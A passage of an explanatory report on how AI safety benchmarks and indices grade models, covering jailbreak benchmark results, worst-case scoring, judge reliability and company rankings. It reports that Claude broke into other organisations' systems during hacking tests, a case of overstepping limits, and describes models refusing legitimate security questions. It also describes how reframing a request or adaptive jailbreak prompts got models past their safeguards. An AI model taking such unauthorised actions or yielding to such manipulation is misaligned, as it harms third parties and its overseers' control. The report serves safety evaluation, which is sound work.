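MLCommons publishes the hazard grades along with the overall one, so an expert would notice the Poor grade for weapons. But Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade for non-technical people with yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I buy this system?", and these people are the least likely to check the hazard grades.

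### Results with and without attacks

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English results for 15 systems, all from 2024 or earlier. None received Excellent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received Very Good, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received Good. Mistral Large received Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its answers, so a grade applies only to the set-up that MLCommons tested. OLMo, an older model that MLCommons included to show how hard the test is, received Poor.

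Developers can keep their systems out of the results, and those that expect a bad grade have the strongest reason to do so. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for testing but are missing because the companies prohibit such tests or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

The judges' errors can also change a grade. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe answers. They do the same with the reference system's answers, which Ghosh and colleagues expect to cancel out much of the error, but some error remains. Suppose the true violation rates are 2% for a system and 5% for the reference, which would make the system Very Good. If the judges wrongly flag 5% of safe answers, the measured rates are about 6.9% and 9.8%, and the system drops to Good.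 If they wrongly flagged just two safe answers in 1,000, a system that never gave a violating answer would miss the Excellent grade. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can span several grades.

The original test leaves out skilled attackers, so MLCommons has drafted a second one that uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade with jailbreaks than without them, and five fell from Good to Poor. No system did better than Good under attack, and a system could get a Good on this test with a violation rate of up to 23%. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them.

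Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says of the jailbreak results that safety performance "dropped across all models tested". This is consistent with four systems keeping their grades, because a score can get worse without crossing into a lower band.

### From 1,188 test items to one letter

The Systemic Risk Index, which the research group EuroSafeAI published in September 2026, reuses other researchers' public tests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* explains how its team selected 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, sorted them into the EU's four risks, and tested 18 models from nine companies.

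Developers may have trained their models on public tests, so the researchers don't count a model's answers to the original wording. Another AI model rewrites the items, for example by paraphrasing them or making formal language casual. The researchers also change how some requests are framed, and ask the tested model to reconsider its first answer. They place each request in a realistic setting, with a task for the model and documents to read.

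The setting of a request can greatly change a model's response. Llama 4 Maverick refused a direct request to create AI that spreads propaganda against feminist movements, but it outlined a plan when the same request came from a supposed strategist at a consulting firm, with meeting notes attached.

Each answer gets a score, and safer answers score higher. The researchers average the items in each benchmark, then the benchmarks for each risk, and then the four risks. The dashboard converts the result, a number from 0 to 100, into one of 15 letter grades. The published letters fit 15 equal bands of about 6.7 points, so an A− starts at 80 and a B+ at about 73. Users can view the grades by model or by company.

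### Average and worst-case scores

Users can score the different versions of an item in two ways. The average score counts the model's answers to all the versions, while the worst-case score counts only its least safe answer to each item.

Suppose a model gets two requests, each in four rewritten versions and one realistic setting. It helps with one rewritten version of the first request and refuses everything else. A refusal scores 100 and help scores 0. The first request averages 75 across the rewrites and scores 100 in the realistic setting, or 87.5 overall. The second request scores 100. The model's average score is about 94, but its worst-case score is 50, the mean of the lowest scores for the two requests (0 and 100).

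All 18 models did worse on worst-case scoring, by between 14 and 37 points. The letters in this table apply the dashboard's bands to the models' scores:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 (A) | 73.1 (B) | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 (A−) | 65.4 (B−) | 18.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 77.4 (B+) | 59.3 (C+) | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 (B) | 35.8 (D+) | 36.6 |
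| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 (B) | 50.3 (C) | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 (B−) | 30.8 (D) | 29.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 (C−) | 16.2 (F+) | 28.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average, but Llama's worst-case score is 14 points lower. Llama's failures are spread over more of the requests, so someone who kept rewording a request would have a better chance of getting help from Llama.

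Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a model that fails on 10% of all versions at random will fail on at least one of five versions about 41% of the time. Its average score would be 90 and its worst-case score about 59. With ten versions, its worst-case score would drop to about 35, although the model would be no less safe. Worst-case scores are therefore only comparable between models tested on the same number of versions.

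For judging misuse, the worst-case score is still more useful, because a criminal who gets a refusal can try again. But the name "worst case" is misleading, because the score takes the least safe of a handful of answers to each item and then averages across items, benchmarks and risks. This makes it much milder than the worst-category rule.

### What a B+ can contain

Anthropic came first with a B+ and xAI third with a C+, both on worst-case scoring:

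| Risk | Anthropic | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN | A− (85.7) | B− (65.4) |
| Cyber offence | B (73.3) | B (71.2) |
| Loss of control | B+ (75.4) | B− (60.2) |
| Harmful manipulation | C+ (59.8) | C− (41.4) |
| Overall | B+ (73.5) | C+ (59.6) |

Anthropic's B+ therefore includes an A− and a C+. Under the worst-category rule, Anthropic would get a C+ and xAI a C−.

Even the grade for a single risk can combine very different results. xAI's B− for CBRN is the average of two benchmark results: an A+ on HarmBench, which contains direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, and a D+ on SOSBench, which contains requests for help specific enough to be useful in practice. The D+ is more worrying, but readers have to expand the row to see it.

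The benchmarks also have very unequal weights. The loss-of-control grade makes up a quarter of the overall score and comes from one benchmark, a set of forced-choice questions about whether the model wants power, resources or survival. Manipulation has 11 benchmarks, so each counts for about 2% of the overall score.

Many of those 11 benchmarks have little to do with manipulating people. One has models rate political leaders, another has them name a country's role models, and a third uses a mid-20th-century questionnaire to look for authoritarian attitudes. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an earlier certificate that graded models on similar criteria: human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and socially harmful actions. Anthropic got an A on requests for harmful political content and an A− on refusing to act as an unethical persuader. Its C+ comes mainly from the other benchmarks,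 so the grade is weak evidence that Claude would help to manipulate an election.

A model can also get a good grade by refusing too much. The researchers measured how often models answered legitimate security questions, and Anthropic scored 55 while Mistral scored 99. They left this test out of the grades because it measures usefulness, so the cyber grade does not penalise a model that refuses to write any code.

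Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Its index omits manipulation and bias because the right response to them is a matter of judgement. Omitting them makes the score easier to defend, but leaves out a risk that the EU requires developers to assess.

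### Adding capability to the score

A capable model can do more damage than a weak one when its safeguards fail. The dashboard therefore lets users lower the scores of capable models with a slider:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's capability on a general intelligence index, and w is the weight the user gives to capability, from 0 to 1. For a model with s = 80, c = 65 and w = 0.5, the combined score is the square root of 80 × 35, or about 53. At w = 0 the combined score is 80, and at w = 1 it is 35 whatever the value of s.

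The weight can change which model looks safer. At w = 0, a weaker model with s = 50 and c = 20 scores 30 points lower than the other model. At w = 0.5, it scores about 63, which is ten points higher than the other model. The two models tie at a weight of about 0.36.

Nobody has evidence for the right weight, because the formula doesn't estimate harm. The capability score also covers general ability, so a model that is excellent at ordinary office work loses points even if it knows little about weapons. The slider shows how much a ranking depends on the weight, but a user who wants to favor a particular company can probably find a setting that does so.

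### Checking the judges and the readers

Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers that had no fixed answer key. Their agreement with two human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.82 between the two humans. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The agreement is good, but it is based on fewer than 100 answers, only five of them about loss of control. The judges also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest grades. The comparison shows no sign of a large bias, but it is too small to rule out a modest one in favour of their own companies' models.

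The rewriting was less reliable. A human checked 96 rewritten items and found that 83% still tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% did for manipulation. This matters most for worst-case scoring, because a model's lowest score may come from a version that no longer tests the original harm.

The researchers also asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and rate their agreement with 13 statements about it. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. Twelve thought the dashboard made clear that one overall score isn't enough to call a company safe.

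The researchers recruited only 21 people, choosing those who were easy to reach. Even if the sample had been random, the share of all users who understood the score's limits could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Participants also rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they were right. Someone who wrongly believed that an A− meant a model contained little information about weapons could honestly say they understood the score.

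### Why xAI gets both a C+ and an F

The Systemic Risk Index and the AI Safety Index grade the same nine companies:

| Company | Systemic Risk Index, September 2026 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B | C |
| xAI | C+ | F |
| Z.ai | C+ | D− |
| Google or Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Alibaba | C | D− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | F+ | F |

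Five companies have the same rank in the Systemic Risk Index as in the AI Safety Index. The largest difference is for xAI, which ranks third in the Systemic Risk Index and seventh in the AI Safety Index.

The grades differ mainly because the Systemic Risk Index scores how models answer text requests, while the AI Safety Index mostly scores what companies do. A company can therefore deserve a C+ from one and an F from the other. The missing model card for Grok 4 and the unanswered survey, for example, don't affect whether Grok refuses a request for malware. The Systemic Risk Index also doesn't test images, so it misses the sexual images that lowered xAI's grade for current harms.

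But this doesn't explain everything, because xAI's models do much worse on some other tests of model behaviour. The Future of Life Institute (2025) gave its reviewers the results of a Stanford safety benchmark on which Grok 4 scored 0.40 out of 1, the lowest of eight models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90. The Systemic Risk Index tested later versions, Grok 4.3 and 4.5, which xAI may have improved.

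Grok 4.5 also did badly in July 2026, when the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that attackers could break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Grok's result fits xAI's D+ for specific weapons requests much better than its overall C+. For a reader worried about weapons, those two results matter more than either company grade.

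### What test scores can show about catastrophic risk

AILuminate and the Systemic Risk Index mostly measure how often a model helps with harmful requests. They usually count a weapon recipe as a failure even if the recipe is wrong. A worse grade therefore doesn't mean that a model is more dangerous, which is also true of the AI Safety Index.

The Systemic Risk Index has one test of dangerous knowledge, WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons. All nine companies get an F or F− on it because their models answer most of the questions correctly. The index does not count WMDP toward its grades, so Anthropic's A− for CBRN reflects how well its models refuse harmful requests.

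Tests of this size also can't rule out rare failures. If a model refuses all 1,000 of AILuminate's weapons prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If people made 100,000 similar requests in a year, a failure rate that high would produce about 300 harmful answers. One useful answer to a capable terrorist could matter more than all the rest, and a failure rate can't show whether such a person would get one.

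Attackers can also try many times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports each test separately, puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and 25% against the second. Attackers who learn from their failures could do better. Ghosh and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a tool that adapted its prompts to the target raised its success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

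Adding benchmarks to an index doesn't necessarily make it more informative. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. An index with 19 benchmarks may therefore contain far fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence.

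Loss of control is the hardest risk to grade from safety tests. A model whose questionnaire answers show no desire for power may still take unauthorised actions when it has tools and a goal, as Claude did when it broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. AILuminate does not test actions, and the Systemic Risk Index's realistic settings give models documents to read but no real systems to misuse.

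Bad results are more informative than good ones. MLCommons writes that its tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning they can reveal a weakness but can't show that a system is safe. If a chatbot helps with weapons when someone simply asks, its developer can fix the problem or delay the release without knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe.
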